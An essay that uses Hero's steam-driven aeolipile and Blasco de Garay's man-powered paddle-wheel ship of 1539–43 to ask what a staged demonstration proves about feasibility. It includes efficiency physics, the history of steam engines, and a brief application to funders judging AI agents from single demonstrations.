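# Does a working demonstration show that a technology is feasible? The aeolipile, de Garay's ship and AI

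## What are the two steam stories, and what do they ask about AI?

The aeolipile was a steam device of the ancient Mediterranean. Its best-known form was a hollow metal ball that spun as steam escaped through two bent pipes. It worked, but no record survives of it doing any useful work. The second story is about a ship that a Spaniard named Blasco de Garay moved with paddle wheels turned by men. Nineteenth-century histories of steam navigation placed this story next to the aeolipile and mistakenly reported that steam drove the ship through Barcelona harbour in 1543, some two and a half centuries before the first practical steamboats.

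Both stories are relevant to anyone deciding whether to spend money on a new machine. If they see a device work in a demonstration, what can they conclude about whether somebody can build a useful one?

### The ball and the ship

The older description of an aeolipile comes from the Roman architect Vitruvius, in *On Architecture*, written in the first century BC. His device was a hollow bronze ball with one very small opening. The experimenter pours in water and sets the ball before a fire. Once the water boils, a strong blast comes out of the hole, but the ball does not spin. Vitruvius used the device to explain wind, which he believed arises when heat meets moisture. He thought that this "slight and very short experiment" let people judge the laws of the heavens. The ball does behave as he described, but wind comes from differences in air pressure.

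Hero of Alexandria, a Greek writer on mechanics, described the spinning version, probably in the first century AD. In *The pneumatics of Hero of Alexandria*, a lidded cauldron of water sits over a fire. A bent tube carries steam up through the lid and into a hollow ball, which turns between the end of the tube and a pivot on the opposite side. Two short pipes stick out from opposite sides of the ball, and their ends point in opposite directions. Steam rushing out of each pipe pushes the pipe back the other way. Because the two pushes act in opposite directions on opposite sides of the ball, they make it turn.

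Hero did not explain what the ball was for. His book covers 78 devices, including a pump for fighting fires and a temple vessel that pours only when a worshipper puts in a coin, and its introduction says that some such devices meet pressing needs while others "produce amazement and alarm". The heading "The Steam-Engine" is not Hero's. It comes from the 1851 English translation, whose editor, Bennet Woodcroft, was writing a history of the steam engine at the time. Linda Hall Library's *Hero of Alexandria* counts the ball among Hero's toys. Keyser, in *A New Look at Heron's "Steam Engine"*, suggests a more serious purpose, as a counterexample to Aristotle. Aristotle had argued that nothing can move itself without pushing against something at rest outside it, so that a man sitting in a boat can never blow the boat along, but the ball turns by throwing out its own steam. Keyser's suggestion is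 conjecture, though reasonable, since Hero's book opens with arguments about air and the vacuum. If either the library or Keyser is right, the ball did all that its maker wanted, and only later readers judged it as an engine.

The claim about Barcelona dates from August 1825, when Tomás González, director of the Spanish royal archive at Simancas, sent an account of the trial to the naval historian Martín Fernández de Navarrete. According to González, de Garay had offered Emperor Charles V a machine that would drive large ships in a calm without oars or sails, and had demonstrated it on a 200-ton ship on 17 June 1543. De Garay would not explain how it worked, but onlookers could see a large cauldron of boiling water and a moving wheel on each side of the hull. Navarrete published the account, and for decades many Spaniards honoured de Garay as the inventor of the steamship.

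Rabaey (2015), in *El ingenioso inventor Blasco de Garay, autor de las Cartas en refranes*, reports that the sixteenth-century papers describe a ship of 200 toneles (a Spanish unit of a ship's capacity) with two paddle wheels, turned by forty-odd men, that covered nearly a league, or roughly three miles, in an hour. The ship had no steam engine. The claim that it did, which made the wheels famous, was a nineteenth-century error. The wheels still had some use, because they could move and turn a large ship when there was no wind, whereas Hero's ball did run on steam but was useless as an engine.

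The archives do not show that either steam story misled anyone who paid. Charles V's government paid for much of de Garay's work and knew that men would work the device, since the money the Emperor sent in 1542 included the keep of the forty or fifty men needed. Hero's description of the ball mentions no patron or buyer. The steamship story did mislead readers three centuries later, but they had mostly national pride at stake.

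### What a showing can establish

Suppose an inventor builds a machine that makes omelettes and invites a café owner to watch it.

He has arranged a **demonstration**, which is a showing of a device or system at work, set up by someone who wants the audience to believe something about it. He wants her to believe that the machine can cook. He has also brought his own eggs, all of one size, warmed the pan before she arrived and decided to make only plain omelettes. That makes it a **staged demonstration**, one in which somebody has chosen or arranged the task, the setting or the footage so that the showing succeeds. Staging need not be dishonest. Most people would do the same for an important guest, and the café owner may well expect it. It becomes dishonest if he tells her that the eggs came from her own fridge.

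The machine produces a good omelette, so it has the **capability**, which means only that it can do the task at least once under favourable conditions. The café needs a **deployable capability**, something the machine does reliably, at an acceptable cost, in the place where it will work. That might mean making eighty omelettes between seven and ten on a Saturday morning, from whatever eggs the supplier sent, for less than the café pays a cook, and with nobody standing by to unjam it.

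**Feasibility** is different because it concerns a machine that does not exist yet. A useful omelette machine is feasible if the inventor can build one with the means and time available to him. The machine on his counter might fail badly, but a useful one might still be feasible if the current one needs only a stronger hinge and three months' work. Or the current one might look nearly finished but have a fault he has no idea how to fix, such as an inability to handle eggs of different sizes.

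The café owner is a **funder**, here meaning anyone who commits money on the strength of a demonstration, whether a ruler, an investor, a public agency or a buyer. How good the omelette is as evidence depends on why she is committing the money. If she buys the machine as it stands, she needs a deployable capability today. If she lends the inventor money to finish it, she can tolerate a machine that jams, and she has to judge its feasibility.

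De Garay understood the distinction and used it in his argument. After the Barcelona trial, Rabaey reports, he wrote that his device would get better every day because all man-made things improve with time. That may be true of most devices people keep working on, but his claim was about a future machine, and the afternoon's run in the harbour could give it only limited support.

The aeolipile shows how hard it can be to judge feasibility. If a spectator in Alexandria had watched the ball spin and concluded that steam would one day drive heavy machinery, he would have been right, but more than sixteen centuries early. He would have been wrong if he expected the ball itself to do it. A neighbour who dismissed the idea would have been right about their own lifetimes. Feasibility depends on who will build the thing, with what, and by when, and a demonstration can help answer a funder's question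 only if the question specifies these.

### The two errors

After watching a demonstration, a funder can mistakenly pay for something nobody can build or refuse something that somebody could have built.

Some invented figures show how the two possible mistakes compare. The inventor wants £20,000 to finish his machine. A machine that could cope with Saturday mornings would be worth £60,000 to the café over its working life. If the owner pays and the machine never works, she loses £20,000. If she refuses and it would have worked, she misses a gain of £40,000. If the chance that he succeeds is *p*, her expected gain from paying is 60,000*p* − 20,000, which is above zero whenever *p* is more than one third.

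So she has to decide whether the machine's chance of working is better than one in three, which is a lower bar than believing it will probably work. The omelette matters to her decision only if it moves her estimate across that threshold. If a hopeless machine could have made the same omelette with the same eggs and the same warm pan, the omelette should not change her estimate at all. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a working machine were worth only £25,000 to her, she would need to be at least 80 per cent sure before paying the same £20,000, and a demonstration that was good enough in the first case would be too weak.

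This leaves out, for example, that she might pay in stages or ask for a second visit with her own eggs, and that a small business may not survive a loss that a large one would hardly notice. But it explains why neither "believe nothing until it is proved" nor "back anything that works once" is a sound general rule, since each avoids one of the mistakes by making the other as often as possible.

The mistakes also leave different evidence. After a failure, the machine and a record of its cost remain. A refusal usually leaves nothing, because the machine is never built and nobody can say how it would have turned out. The exceptions are inventions that succeeded with someone else's money. Those refusals become famous, while the thousands of sensible ones are forgotten. Anyone who reasons from well-known stories about inventions, including the steam stories, is therefore working from a badly skewed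 sample.

### What happened, what people saw, what people reported

The arithmetic above works only if the café owner knows what she is looking at. In practice, her evidence depends on what the device did, what the audience saw, and what people later reported. Any one of these can go wrong even if the other two don't.

Suppose that the pan stuck halfway through and the inventor's brother, behind the counter, freed it with a spatula. The machine did most of the cooking, but from her side of the counter the owner saw only an omelette slide on to a plate. That evening she tells her business partner that the machine can do breakfast. Nobody has lied, unless the brother was there to help unnoticed, but the partner now believes the machine can do something it never came close to doing. If he decides whether to fund it, the decision rests with the person who knows least about what happened.

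What Hero's ball did is well established, because his instructions are clear enough for a reader to follow the steam from the cauldron to the two pipes. There is no evidence about an audience, since he described the device and not a demonstration of it. The problem arose in later reporting, when an editor looking for the steam engine's ancestors printed the description under the name "steam engine".

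What people learned about the ship at Barcelona depended on where they were. Enrique de Toledo, treasurer general of the Crown of Aragon, watched from the shore and wrote that everyone there had marvelled. The treasurer Rávago went aboard and also liked the device, but he noted that it needed fifty men working almost as hard as rowers. Charles V was absent and relied on letters. None of them was mistaken about what drove the ship. González's 1825 account, however, has a boiler and doesn't mention the men. It also gives the speed as two leagues in three hours, whereas Rávago had estimated three leagues in two.

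A funder who has checked all three links and found them sound has established a capability, in the sense that she knows the thing happened. She needs a separate inference to conclude that the capability is deployable or that a better machine is feasible, and funding decisions usually depend on that inference.

### The question for AI

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also demonstrate their systems to audiences who may pay for them. They choose the task and sometimes which recording to release. The question is how far a narrow or staged demonstration of an AI capability is evidence that anyone can put that capability to use. The answer has to allow for the fact that a funder can believe such a demonstration too readily or dismiss it too soon.

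Companies now face decisions like this one. A software firm invites an insurer to watch an AI agent, a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself. The agent reads a customer's claim for a burst pipe, checks it against the policy, works out the sum due and approves the payment, all in four minutes. The firm then offers a contract to handle the 5,000 claims the insurer receives each week.

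If the agent gets one claim in fifty wrong, a hundred customers a week will receive the wrong answer. The insurer will need staff to find those errors, and they will have to reread a large part of the other 4,900 claims, which could use up the saving that justified the contract. If the agent gets one claim in 5,000 wrong, it will make about one bad decision a week, and an insurer that turns it down will go on paying for work that its competitors get done cheaply. The right decision therefore depends on the error rate, and the sums involved are large. But even the less accurate agent would settle the burst-pipe claim correctly 98 times in 100, so the insurer's managers could hardly have told from one success which agent they were being offered.

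## How much work could the aeolipile do, and why did no engine follow?

Nobody in antiquity measured the power of an aeolipile. Modern model-makers have built copies from Hero's description, and one of them attached his to a small crane and timed how fast it lifted a weight. It produced about a tenth of a watt. This low power largely explains why Hero's ball never became an engine, but not why nobody in the ancient world built another kind of steam engine. Historians have argued about that for more than a century.

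### The parts

The hardest part of Hero's device to build is the joint where the steam tube meets the ball, because the ball has to turn freely while steam flows in through its side. Bentley (2007), in *The Æolipile*, describes how he solved this in his brass replica. The arm that carries the steam meets the ball in a sleeve. The opposite arm is solid and ends in a cone-shaped point, which sits in a cone-shaped dent in the ball. Steam pressure holds the ball in position by pushing it away from the open arm and onto the point. The ball turns 1,500 times a minute on steam at only 1.8 pounds per square inch (about an eighth of an atmosphere) above the surrounding air pressure.

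The classicist J. G. Landels, who also built a working copy, found that a joint of this kind leaks steam if it is loose and wastes energy in friction if it is tight, according to Papadopoulos in *Heron of Alexandria*. In *Hero's steam engine*, A. Evan Lewis describes five years of work on his own versions. Ball bearings failed because the seals that kept the steam in caused too much friction, and plain bronze bearings failed too. His engine ran only when he copied the small pivots on a model made by his grandfather, a steam engineer. Tightening the pivots reduced the leak and raised the pressure, which made the ball spin faster, but tightening them further added enough friction to slow it down again.

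### Why 5,400 turns a minute is slow

Lewis's best ball was 12 centimetres across and reached 5,400 revolutions a minute with no load. He believes this is the highest speed reported for an aeolipile, but it was still far too slow to use the steam efficiently.

Call the speed of the steam as it leaves the nozzle *w*, measured from the nozzle, and the speed of the nozzle round its circle *u*. The nozzle moves forwards while the steam shoots backwards, so a bystander sees the steam leave at *w* − *u*. If a kilogram of steam leaves each second, it pushes the nozzle forwards with a force of *w* − *u* newtons. Power is force times speed, so that kilogram does (*w* − *u*)*u* joules of work on the ball. The departing steam also keeps some energy in its own motion, ½(*w* − *u*)² joules, and this does nothing useful. Together the two amounts come to ½(*w* − *u*)(*w* + *u*). Dividing the work by that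 total gives the share of the energy that an ideal ball, with no friction or leaks, would capture:

efficiency = 2*u* / (*w* + *u*)

If the ball is stationary, *u* is zero and so is the efficiency, however fast the steam escapes. If the nozzle moves at half the speed of the jet, the ball captures two-thirds of the energy. This share approaches 100 per cent as the nozzle's speed nears the jet's, but the force available to drive a load then falls almost to zero.

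Lewis's appendix, *Calculation of the power required to lift a weight*, takes 377 metres a second as the jet's top speed, because steam leaving a simple hole cannot exceed the speed of sound in the steam. At 5,400 revolutions a minute, the nozzles moved at about 34 metres a second. At these speeds, even a perfect ball would have converted only about 17 per cent of the energy in its jets into work, according to the formula. To convert two-thirds, it would have had to turn 30,000 times a minute. A load slows the ball, and Lewis's turned at about 3,500 revolutions a minute while lifting, which lowers the ideal share to 11 per cent.

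### A tenth of a watt

A finger on the ball will stop an aeolipile, but gears can trade its speed for turning force. Lewis therefore thought it unfair to dismiss the engine for stopping so easily, as people often do. He fitted a worm gear, a screw that turns a toothed wheel, which Hero knew and used in other machines. The gear reduced the speed by a factor of 44, and the engine then raised 300 grams by half a metre in about 15 seconds, a power output of about 0.1 watts.

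For the 1-millimetre nozzles used in this test, his table gives a theoretical output of about 3 watts, so the engine delivered roughly a thirtieth of what he predicted. His higher theoretical figure of up to 9 watts is for nozzles 1.5 millimetres wide. The engine converted 0.0128 per cent of the heat entering the boiler into work, and an earlier version converted only 0.0071 per cent.

Lewis does not trace where the rest of the energy went, but his measurements allow a rough estimate. The boiler brought 800 millilitres of water to the boil in six minutes, which implies that it took in about 781 watts. At that rate it could make about 0.3 grams of steam a second. If all the steam left through the nozzles at 377 metres a second, the power at each stage would have been roughly as follows.

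| Stage | Power |
|---|---|
| Heat entering the water | 781 watts |
| Motion of the steam jets | 21 watts |
| Work on an ideal ball at 3,500 revolutions a minute | 2.3 watts |
| Work measured at the crane | 0.1 watts |

The largest loss occurs before the steam reaches the nozzles. Most of the heat goes into vaporising the water, and at such low pressure very little of it becomes motion, while the rest leaves with the exhaust. Lewis's theoretical efficiency of 1.5 per cent excludes this heat, and including it would reduce the figure to about 0.25 per cent. Because the ball turns slowly, it also fails to capture nearly nine-tenths of the energy in the jets. Leaks, friction and the gearing account for most of the remaining loss, although the steam may also have left more slowly than 377 metres a second.

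A man doing steady physical work produces about 75 watts, as much as some 750 of Lewis's engines. A crew of forty turning de Garay's paddle wheels would produce about 3,000 watts, as much as some 30,000 engines. The boilers for that many engines would take in 23 million watts, which means burning about five tonnes of dry wood an hour even if no heat escaped from the fires. These comparisons come from neither Lewis nor the Spanish records.

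Powering a ship with thousands of grapefruit-sized balls would be impractical, and a larger machine would do better. Lewis calculates that a ball with nozzles 2.25 millimetres wide, turning 12,000 times a minute, might produce 50 to 64 watts, which is nearly one man's work. But his own engine reached less than half that speed, even with no load. The machine would also use about nine litres of water an hour, and somebody would have to fetch the water, cut the wood and tend the fire. Landels, quoted by Papadopoulos, concluded that a working version would have been "a labor-using device rather than a labor-saving one". Lewis suggests that efficiency might not matter where firewood is unlimited. But even with free wood, the owner would have to employ at least one worker to run a machine that did the work of one man at most.

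Keyser thinks Hero would have chosen a different design if he had wanted power, because a sphere is harder to make than a cylinder, stores too little momentum to run smoothly under a changing load, and is awkward to connect to gears. Hero knew about water wheels and had described a windmill, so he could have aimed a jet of steam at a bladed wheel, as the Italian engineer Giovanni Branca proposed in 1629. Lewis's crane shows the gearing was possible, and Lewis defends the sphere because it meets little air resistance as it spins. A bladed wheel would also have needed very high speeds, which weakens Keyser's argument. Still, Keyser and Lewis agree that Hero was not trying to build a source of power.

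### Slaves, cylinders and coal

The physics shows that the aeolipile was not a practical steam engine that people in antiquity overlooked, but it leaves open whether they could have built a different kind. Hero described pumps with pistons and valves, and an organ whose windmill worked a piston through a rocking beam. Lewis argues that the Greeks had enough of the components to arrive at a piston engine by trial and error.

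One old explanation for why no engine followed is slavery. Flohr (2016), in *Innovation and Society in the Roman World*, traces it to the German classicist Hermann Diels, who argued in 1914 that slave owners had little reason to look for alternatives to manual labour and that the elite looked down on technical work. The historian Moses Finley gave the argument its standard form in 1965. He held that cheap labour, much of it unfree, was easy to find and that the rich did not try to get the highest return on their investments, so the technical progress that did occur did little to raise output.

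The archaeologist Kevin Greene replied in 2000, using much evidence that Finley had not known about. In his account, the spread of iron made farming more productive and large buildings possible. Two years later Andrew Wilson pointed to water power in grain milling and mining. Finley's view has since lost most of its support, and Kolb (2015), in *Epigraphy as a Source on Ancient Technology*, calls it outdated. Some historians, notably Walter Scheidel, still doubt that the Romans did much more than spread techniques adopted from the Greek east.

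Slave owners have often used machines. Keyser points out that Roman slaves trod water wheels to drain mines in Spain, and that the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, let each slave in the American South process more cotton. Slave owners, like employers, gain from machines that make their workers more productive. Rihll (2021), in *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts*, adds that many slaves in Greek and Roman workshops were skilled, and that the prospect of freedom gave them a reason to improve their methods.

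These replies refute the claim that slavery stopped technical progress in general. Cheap labour may still have held back steam power, because the less a worker costs, the better an engine has to be before anyone will buy it. Water wheels raised the standard further, since they gave steady power without fuel. But cheap labour cannot be the main reason the aeolipile wasn't adopted, because it needed a full-time attendant to do less than one man's work, which made it a bad purchase at any wage.

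Materials are a more promising explanation. A piston engine needs a large, smooth, close-fitting cylinder. Devereaux (2022), in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?*, argues that the Romans had no use for such cylinders and so never learned to make them well, whereas European rulers had spent three centuries competing to build better cannon, which are strong cylinders closed at one end. He allows that the Romans might have cast the parts in bronze, but thinks this would have caused other problems. This obstacle may not have been decisive, since the first successful piston engines had brass cylinders. Lewis doubts that Greek boilers could have held much more than 15 pounds per square inch, but those engines ran on steam barely above atmospheric pressure.

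Keyser objects more broadly to explanations of this kind, because saying that the ancients lacked some necessary part leaves unexplained why they did not invent it. He argues that ideas and devices build on earlier ones, slowly at first, and that it is a mistake to assume that something must have blocked them. That is a useful warning, but it does not explain why the engine appeared in one place and not another. Fuel and a paying use explain that better, and the engine that finally succeeded needed both.

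### Newcomen's engine

In 1712 the English ironmonger Thomas Newcomen built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine. A large beam rocked on a central support, with pump rods hanging from one end and a piston from the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up while low-pressure steam filled the cylinder below it. A valve then let in a spray of cold water, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum. The atmosphere pushed the piston down, and the beam lifted the rods and the water.

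Newcomen's engine did not descend from the aeolipile. Hero's ball turns because steam rushes out of it, whereas in Newcomen's engine the steam condenses to leave a partial vacuum under a piston, and the air outside pushes the piston down. Lewis calculates that each of his 1-millimetre nozzles gives a push of 0.09 newtons, about the weight of nine grams. On a piston half a metre across with a perfect vacuum beneath it, the atmosphere presses with the weight of two tonnes. Newcomen's vacuum was far from perfect, but his engine still gave a slow, heavy stroke, which is what a pump needs.

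It also wasted a lot of fuel, because each spray of cold water chilled the cylinder and the next charge of steam had to reheat it. An engine that turned only one joule in every 200 into work would be ruinously expensive to run if its fuel came a long way by cart, but the waste would hardly matter beside a heap of coal. Devereaux argues that this is why the mine had to be a coal mine. At an iron or gold mine, adding men or animals would have been cheaper than bringing in fuel, and an engine burning local timber would soon have used up the nearby trees.

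Britain had deep coal mines because it was short of wood. Devereaux reports that forest covered only about 15 per cent of England by the year 1000 and went on shrinking. From the sixteenth century people turned to coal for cooking and heating, and once they had dug out the seams near the surface, they mined below the water table, where mines flood. By the late 1600s mine owners badly needed better pumps and had almost free fuel at the pithead.

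The Romans also needed to pump water out of mines, as the water wheels in Spain show, but they lacked flooded coal mines, where fuel for an engine would have been at hand. They burned some coal, but mostly wood and charcoal. Charcoal gives about as much heat per kilogram as coal, but it was expensive to make and carry. Devereaux concludes that Romans who received Newcomen's plans would have needed to develop new techniques to build the engine, and would have had no profitable use for it.

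His account is persuasive about why the engine succeeded where it did. It is harder to say whether every condition was necessary because, as he points out, the Industrial Revolution began only once, so there is no second case to compare it with. Cheap fuel and flooded mines made the first engine profitable and kept engines in use for decades. This gave engineers such as James Watt the opportunity to improve them and a commercial reason to do so, which the aeolipile never provided because no owner was losing money on its faults.

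### Did anyone offer the ball to a patron?

Ancient inventors took their work to rulers. In one story Flohr discusses, a man presented the emperor Tiberius with unbreakable glass, and Tiberius had him executed for fear that it would lower the price of gold and silver. In another, an engineer offered Vespasian a cheap device for moving heavy columns up the Capitoline Hill. Vespasian rewarded him but did not use the device, because he preferred to keep paying the porters. Finley took such stories as evidence of hostility to invention. Flohr replies that both inventors expected a reward, which makes sense only if rewards were common enough to hope for. Keyser adds that Dionysius I, ruler of Syracuse, sponsored the invention of the catapult in 399 BC.

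None of these inventions used steam. No ancient text that Keyser, Lewis, Flohr or Papadopoulos cites shows Hero or anyone else offering the ball to a patron as a source of power. Few technical records survive, so the lack of such a text is weak evidence by itself. But it fits the measurements, because a patron who asked for a trial would have seen the ball slowly lift a weight about as heavy as an apple and a half.

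According to Lewis and Keyser, modern books that say Hero's engine opened temple doors confuse it with another of his devices. In that device, a fire on an altar heated air, the air drove water into a hanging bucket, and the falling bucket pulled the doors open.

### What became of the spinning jet

Engineers returned to Hero's principle long after piston engines became common. In 1784 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian inventor, made a model driven by escaping steam, and Keyser notes that Watt judged it impractical. Watt had good reason, since no workshop of the time could make a rotor that would run safely at the speeds required by the formula.

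Half a century later, William Avery of Syracuse, New York, sold a few dozen engines that worked like the aeolipile, many of them to sawmills. Steam escaped from the ends of a long hollow arm, whose tips moved much faster than the aeolipile's small ball could. Circular saws also run fast, so they suited the engine better than pumps would have. The engines did useful work, but they were noisy, hard to keep at a steady speed and prone to breaking down, and their owners gave them up.

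In 1883 the Swedish engineer Gustaf de Laval used a small steam reaction wheel to drive his cream separator, a drum that spins milk so quickly that the heavier liquid moves outwards and leaves the cream in the middle. The separator needed high speed, and his wheel turned about 40,000 times a minute, over seven times as fast as Lewis's ball. But he soon replaced the wheel with a design that aimed jets of steam at blades.

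In 1884 the British engineer Charles Parsons solved the problem by letting steam expand a little at a time through many rows of fixed and moving blades, instead of making the rotor keep up with a very fast jet. The steam gained only a moderate speed in each row, which the moving blades could match, and it pushed them both as it arrived and as it left. In 1897 his turbine drove a small ship, the *Turbinia*, at more than 30 knots in front of the assembled British fleet. The turbine used the same recoil that had turned Hero's ball, but Parsons needed precisely machined steel, high-pressure boilers and a century of experience with other steam engines to make it useful.

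## What did de Garay show, and how did it become a steamship?

Between 1539 and 1543 Blasco de Garay tested his paddle wheels five times, on four ships, and men turned the wheels every time. Rabaey has reconstructed the trials from the many letters written by de Garay and the officials who watched him, most of them now in the royal archive at Simancas. The wheels moved the ships but needed far more men than de Garay had promised.

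### The offer of 1539

De Garay was a poor gentleman from Toledo. Nothing in the records shows that he was an officer or even a sailor, though later books call him a navy captain. He presented Charles V with a list of inventions in the winter of 1538–39, while the Emperor was in Toledo. The most important was an instrument for moving galleys, the long warships of the Mediterranean, without oarsmen. He wrote that four men working it would produce more movement than all the rowers together, and that it would fit a high-sided sailing ship just as well.

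He also offered to raise a sunken ship from more than a hundred fathoms with only two men, to let a man stay under water for as long as he liked, to keep a candle burning under water, and to make fresh water from brackish wherever there was firewood. Rabaey can confirm that de Garay later built two of the things he offered, the paddle-wheel device and a portable mill for grinding grain. Some of the others were far beyond anyone in the sixteenth century, and a cautious official might have rejected the whole list because of them.

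The government replied on 29 March 1539 with a conditional promise. If de Garay did what he had offered, and the trial showed that the result was useful, the Emperor would reward him in proportion. A machine that worked but had no use would therefore earn de Garay nothing. The Emperor also paid for the experiment. Other orders of the same date told the officials who supplied the fleets at Málaga to give de Garay smiths, carpenters, iron, timber and a place to work, and to report on what he was doing.

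De Garay accepted these terms and tightened them. In 1540 he proposed that the Emperor owe him the reward only once the device had done all he claimed on both a ship and a galley, with no fault that would give anyone reason not to use it.

### The five trials

The speeds below are in leagues, each about three and a half English miles. People on board or on shore estimated them, and several of the estimates are de Garay's own.

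| Trial | Ship | Wheels and men | Distance in an hour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Málaga, 4 October 1539 | 250 toneles, old and heavy | 6 wheels, 18 men | Nearly a league | Parts broke, and the machinery got in the crew's way |
| Málaga, 2 July 1540 | 100 toneles, loaded with wheat | 2 wheels, 6 men | Half a league | The captains on board approved |
| Málaga, 7 July 1542 | About 240 toneles | Wheels at the bow and amidships; money sent for 40 or 50 men | Fast at first, then very slow | The men could not keep up the effort |
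| Málaga, 11 July 1542 | The same ship | The same, with fewer and shorter paddles | A quarter of a league | Officials advised spending no more |
| Barcelona, 17 June 1543 | 200 toneles | 2 wheels, forty-odd men | Nearly a league | Praise from the witnesses, but hard work for the men |

After the breakages of 1539, de Garay made the machinery smaller and cut the number of wheels from six to two. More than a hundred people were on board for the next trial, including ships' captains, pilots and sailors. The ship went almost as close to the shore as a galley could, and it turned round many times, faster than a galley would have. Afterwards, de Garay wanted to make the device cheaper, easy to fit and remove, and gentler in its motion so that it would last. He also proposed covering the mechanism with a few planks.

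The trials of 1542 went badly. De Garay had mounted some lead-weighted wheels inside the ship, so close to their supports that they rubbed, and each paddle wheel carried twelve very large blades. The ship moved off quickly, but soon the men could hardly turn the wheels. Four days later he tried again with six blades per wheel, cut down to two feet, and the ship covered a quarter of a league in an hour, much slower than walking pace.

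One witness, Captain Gracián de Aguirre, had been on board in 1540 and had liked what he saw. He now reported that the labour was intolerable and that the men could not have kept it up for three hours. The wheels at the bow got in the way of the anchors, and those amidships made the sails harder to handle. All the wheels took up space needed for guns between the decks, and the ship's boat could not come alongside. He added that the blades would break easily in a fight.

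Aguirre had therefore approved a light device on a small ship and rejected a heavy one on a large ship. Francisco Verdugo, a supply official at Málaga, also wrote that the effect was much less encouraging on a ship of 240 toneles than on one of 100. The trial of 1540 had been a genuine success, but it gave little evidence of how the device would work on the bigger ships that the Emperor wanted to move.

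De Garay went back to two wheels at Barcelona. His crew were casual labourers who had never done the work before, and a dirty hull slowed the ship. He argued that men with a few days' practice would do better, that anyone could learn to turn the wheels in two days, and that the effort was less continuous than rowing. He may have been right, but he never got the chance to show it.

### How many men?

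In September 1540 de Garay sent the Emperor a forecast. To cover more than a league an hour in a calm, with no current, a ship of 100 toneles would need 12 men, one of 150 toneles 16, and so on up to 36 for the largest ships, of 400 toneles. To cover more than a league and a half an hour, these ships would need 18, 24 and 54 men.

He seems to have got these numbers by assuming that speed rises in proportion to the number of men. Two months earlier, six men had moved 100 toneles at half a league an hour, so he expected 12 men to double that speed and 18 to triple it. But the drag on a hull grows roughly with the square of its speed, and power is drag times speed, so the power needed grows roughly with the cube. Moving the same ship twice as fast takes about eight times the power, or about 48 men where de Garay allowed 12.

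We can check both rules against the Barcelona trial. De Garay's list adds four men for every 50 toneles, so a ship of 200 toneles should have needed 20 men to exceed a league an hour. He used more than forty and did not quite reach a league an hour. The cube rule fits the trial better. If the larger hull had about 1.6 times the surface in the water, scaling up from the 1540 trial gives about 55 men for nine-tenths of a league an hour. The treasurer Rávago, who was on board, put the number needed at fifty. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the speeds are rough and the wheels had changed between the trials.

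The first trial fits neither rule. Eighteen men reportedly moved the heaviest ship of all at nearly a league an hour, but by the cube rule, that speed would have required more than sixty. A current or a light wind may have helped. According to the 1540 account, the ship had no help from the current, but Rabaey reports no such statement for 1539. The early result probably encouraged de Garay to think that his forecast was modest.

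His forecast for galleys has the same weakness. He promised that 36 men could replace the 144 rowers of a galley with 24 benches on each side. A paddle wheel may waste less effort than an oar, which has to come back through the air after every stroke, but it cannot make one man do the work of four. De Garay's original offer, in which four men would outdo a whole galley, was even less feasible.

De Garay understood that gears add no power when he judged other people's machines. In 1541 the government asked his opinion of some new mills, whose inventors hoped to grind more grain with extra wheels and gears. He answered that grinding twice as much as an ordinary animal-driven mill would take two animals instead of one. The new mills were also harder to build and wore out sooner. He was equally doubtful about a mill that was meant to turn with nothing driving it. He never seems to have applied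 the same test to his own ship, whose gears could not add to the power of the men driving it.

### What it cost and who decided

De Garay had 40 ducats and spent half of them on the journey to Málaga, where he arrived in 1539. A ducat was worth 375 maravedis, enough to buy about 75 pounds of bread at the prices he complained of. By July he had no money left, and he wrote to one of the Emperor's secretaries that he had lain awake wondering whether to sell his cape or his sword to eat. An order to pay him another 40 ducats followed in August. After the trial of 1540, the government granted him 100 more and forbade anyone else to build the device without a royal licence.

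In March 1541 it ordered a trial on a much larger ship and promised him a further 200 ducats. De Garay was ill until July, and when he reached Málaga, the officials there were preparing the Emperor's fleet for an expedition against Algiers and told him to wait until it had sailed. He protested that the town had workmen to spare. The following May the Emperor sent 500 ducats to hire a ship and feed the men, with 50 for de Garay.

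Rabaey lists payments and payment orders for de Garay himself totalling about 430 ducats over four years, but an order did not mean he had been paid. In January 1543 he complained that he was living on credit and had spent more than 100 ducats of his own.

After the trials of July 1542, the paymaster at Málaga, Diego de Cazalla, accepted that de Garay's device could move a ship in a calm but thought it would never do what de Garay hoped. He advised spending nothing more on it, because older methods would do the job better and for less. The Marquis of Mondéjar, the Emperor's captain general in Granada, passed these opinions on, adding that de Garay gave a different account and was offering to fix the faults. He also suggested finding de Garay a post in the artillery, where a clever man could be useful. On 27 August the Emperor accepted this advice. He would put no more money into the device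 but would support de Garay, who might serve in other ways.

Despite the refusal, de Garay asked for a new ship, pointing out that some of the money for the last trial was unspent. When letters failed, he went to court and pleaded in person. In February 1543 the Emperor changed his mind and had the device sent to Barcelona for one more trial.

Immediately after that trial, de Garay urged the government to start building devices for its ships at 150 ducats each. But Charles V was fighting the French, and in October he replied from the front that de Garay should take the matter to Prince Philip, who was governing Spain in his absence. De Garay went back to court and wrote another petition, naming people there who knew the sea or had seen the trial. He also offered to answer any objection, because he believed some earlier reports came from men who did not understand such things. Somebody wrote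 on the petition that this was not needed for now.

Rabaey finds no sign that the navy ever used the wheels. In 1552 de Garay's son, also called Blasco, said his father was dead and offered to build the devices himself for 100 ducats each. Rabaey argues that the inventor was probably also the Toledo writer of the same name, who received a paid position in the cathedral in October 1547 and died within six months. If she is right, the position may have been the Emperor's reward, but she has found no document confirming this.

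### Were the officials right?

The military took up a portable mill that de Garay built in the same years and the same town. This suggests that the officials could recognise a useful machine, and it counts against reading his story as one of an inventor defeated by small-minded men. One man could work the mill, and according to the historian Nicolás García Tapia, whom Rabaey cites, Málaga produced more than twenty for the army and the fleet. De Garay complained that every smith and carpenter in Málaga was making it without paying him.

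They also asked sensible questions about the ship. Mondéjar wanted one or two trustworthy experts on board, and the people who went asked not only whether the ship moved but also how long the men could last and what would happen to the guns, anchors and sails. A buyer today could still use their questions. They were right on the main point, which was that the wheels needed nearly as much human effort as oars and so could not free the galleys from their huge crews.

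They may have undervalued a more modest use of the device, which was manoeuvring. Nearly everyone who watched it noticed how well it turned a ship. Rávago wrote that the ship could turn twice in the time a galley took to turn once, and thought this would help in a battle. Even Aguirre, who wanted to stop the spending, said that if de Garay could cure the faults, the wheels would help ships enter and leave harbour, round a headland, rejoin a scattered fleet and swing round to fire their guns. A sailing ship in a calm had few other ways of doing any of this, and none of these jobs required the men to work all day.

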